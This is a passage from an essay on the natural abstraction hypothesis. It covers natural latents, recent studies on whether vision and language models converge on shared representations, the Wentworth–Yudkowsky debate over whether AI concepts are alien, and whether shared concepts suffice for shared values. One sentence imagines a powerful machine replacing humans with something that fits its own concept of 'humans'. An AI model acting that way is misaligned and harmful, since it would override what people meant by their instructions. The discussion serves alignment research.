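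But the learners also have to divide what they observe into the same two parts, and a different division can give a different result. If X₁ is only the first flip and X₂ is the other 1,999, the kind of coin is no longer redundant, because guessing it from a single flip carries a 10 per cent chance of error. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate regions of space or time, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose how large the regions are.

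Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent must account for the whole connection between two observations, and one must be able to work it out from either observation alone. The heights of two brothers are related because of shared genes and upbringing, but one can't work these out from either height.

Even when M determines L, the function that takes M to L might be extremely complicated. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He expects real systems to be more orderly, because evolution and training favour designs that still work after small changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also doesn't identify which value of M goes with which kind of coin. A map that swapped the two kinds would lose no information but would always be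 wrong, much like an account of Alice on which she hates money.

The diamond in the vault is a harder case than the coin. Suppose the two records are Monday's and Tuesday's videos. If a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, neither video shows that the diamond is gone. So only whether the diamond *appears* to be in the vault is redundant, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for whether it *is* there. We could instead let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the diamond itself. But then the person and the machine would already need shared variables for those parts, and we wanted to know how they could get shared variables.

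### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from images and another from text. They tested it with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest lists in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, and counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the same ten pictures. The more capable language models shared more of the ten with the vision models.

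In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence came from the size of the networks. Larger networks can represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists can look similar by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

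They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity of the two networks' overall arrangements fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore seem to agree more about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

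The result about neighbours is weaker in larger collections. With 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because the collection has no closer match. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million, and the proportion of neighbours shared by one vision model and one language model fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent.

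When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same however large the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that, contrary to the 2024 trend, recent ones did not become more like vision models as they improved at reasoning.

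These results don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires learners to make the same observations, but a vision model and a language model don't, because a picture and its caption contain different information. Models that learn from the same kind of data agree much better, and most everyday concepts, such as "car", are broad categories. But a machine that guards a diamond also has to distinguish a diamond from a good picture of one, and agreement on broad categories may not be enough for that.

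*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It reports that untrained networks are more similar to one another than trained ones are, with similarity scores of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design rather than from what they learned. However, Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates the measure used, so the high score for untrained networks may be partly an artefact. A more troubling finding is that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was greatest on problems where the models reasoned badly.

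*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no agreement on what the networks are converging towards. They might be converging on the structure of the world, or only on people's way of describing it. Nearly all their data are photographs people chose to take and texts people chose to write, so shared data alone could explain many shared concepts. This may not matter much for a machine that keeps learning from people, but convergence on human data gives little reason to expect the same concepts in a machine that gathers its own data with its own instruments.

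Similarity also can't show what a network's states are about. Two networks could match perfectly because both keep track of diamonds, or because both keep track of pictures of diamonds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what fixes content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. It suggests studying how a network uses its states in a task. That would help, but it would mean relying on a causal constraint as well as convergence.

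### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts are utterly alien and don't consist of the concepts people use. Wentworth thinks their disagreement about this explains most of the difference between their views on the danger from AI. He says that if human concepts had no reasonably short translation into a machine's concepts, he would agree that catastrophe was almost certain. A powerful machine would then be unable to represent what people meant by their instructions, and if it wanted to keep "humans" alive, it might replace them with something that fitted its own version of the concept. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right.

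Yudkowsky's reply in 2024 was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world that any predictor has to model. He expects less agreement about concepts that concern action, and least about those that depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and a machine might instead have several categories for problems solved by different methods, none of which matches the human idea of ease. He thinks human values also depend heavily on how people's own minds work.

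Wentworth accepts that many values do. People want to be happy, for instance, and to have some control over their futures. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that a machine would need concepts of human values simply to predict people, because people act on those values. This seems right for a machine that studies people closely. Biologists can work out what a bat detects by echo without being able to echolocate, and a machine could likewise learn what people find easy. It would still be difficult to tell the machine's concept of what people value from its concept of what they say they value.

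Shared concepts wouldn't be enough to make a machine safe. Yudkowsky suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers could reliably give a machine a chosen goal, even with a good translation. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect today's training methods to do this either, and that his hopes depend on finding other ways to set a machine's goal.

### A world with several sets of joints

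A 2026 objection to the hypothesis is that physics doesn't provide a single set of concepts for learners to converge on, because the theories physicists use at different scales often don't turn smoothly into one another. The ray theory of light, which should be what remains of the wave theory as the wavelength shrinks to zero, predicts infinite brightness wherever rays bunch together, as they do in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. The real pattern there has fine fringes, and the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining them takes ideas from both theories. Similarly, to derive Newton's theory of gravity rigorously from Einstein's, physicists first had to restate Newton's theory in geometrical terms that he never used.

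Even the concepts of a single theory can depend on a choice. The entropy of a gas measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state. In classical physics there are infinitely many, so physicists group them into cells and count the cells. Nothing about the molecules determines how large the cells should be. According to the objection, physics may therefore be a patchwork of theories, each with concepts suited to its own scale. A machine that learned from data at a very different scale might then have concepts with no counterpart in ours.

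This objection seems more serious for Lewis than for Wentworth. Lewis needs chains of definitions that run from fundamental physics to cats, and gaps between theories could break them. Natural latents belong to particular parts of the world, so learners who predict the same parts could share them even if no single theory covered everything. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientific concepts can survive a change of theory in this way. If the new theory agrees with the old one about two parts of the world and fully explains the connection between them, a natural latent from the old theory will have a translation in the new one. The objection does show that a machine will probably share our concepts only if it has to predict things on our scale, as a machine that works among people presumably would.

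### Predicting things and valuing them

Wentworth points out that people care about trees and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields. He has given at least an 85 per cent chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. A machine could therefore have the concepts of a child, a promise and a pain without a concept of how much each matters.

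Shared concepts may also be too vague to settle moral questions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes concepts as clusters without sharp edges. A whale is like a fish in shape and like other mammals in its genes and metabolism, and either grouping can be useful, depending on what one wants to predict. Many moral disputes are about cases at the edge of a cluster, such as whether an embryo is a person, and two learners could share the concept of a person without being able to answer that question.

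Natural abstractions also leave out anything that has no effects far away, but people care about some things that have almost no such effects. A patient might wake during an operation, unable to move, feel terrible pain, and remember nothing afterwards. The pain might make no difference to anything the surgeon, the patient's family or the patient later observes. Someone who wanted only to predict those observations would not need a concept of that pain, but most people think it matters a great deal whether the patient felt it.
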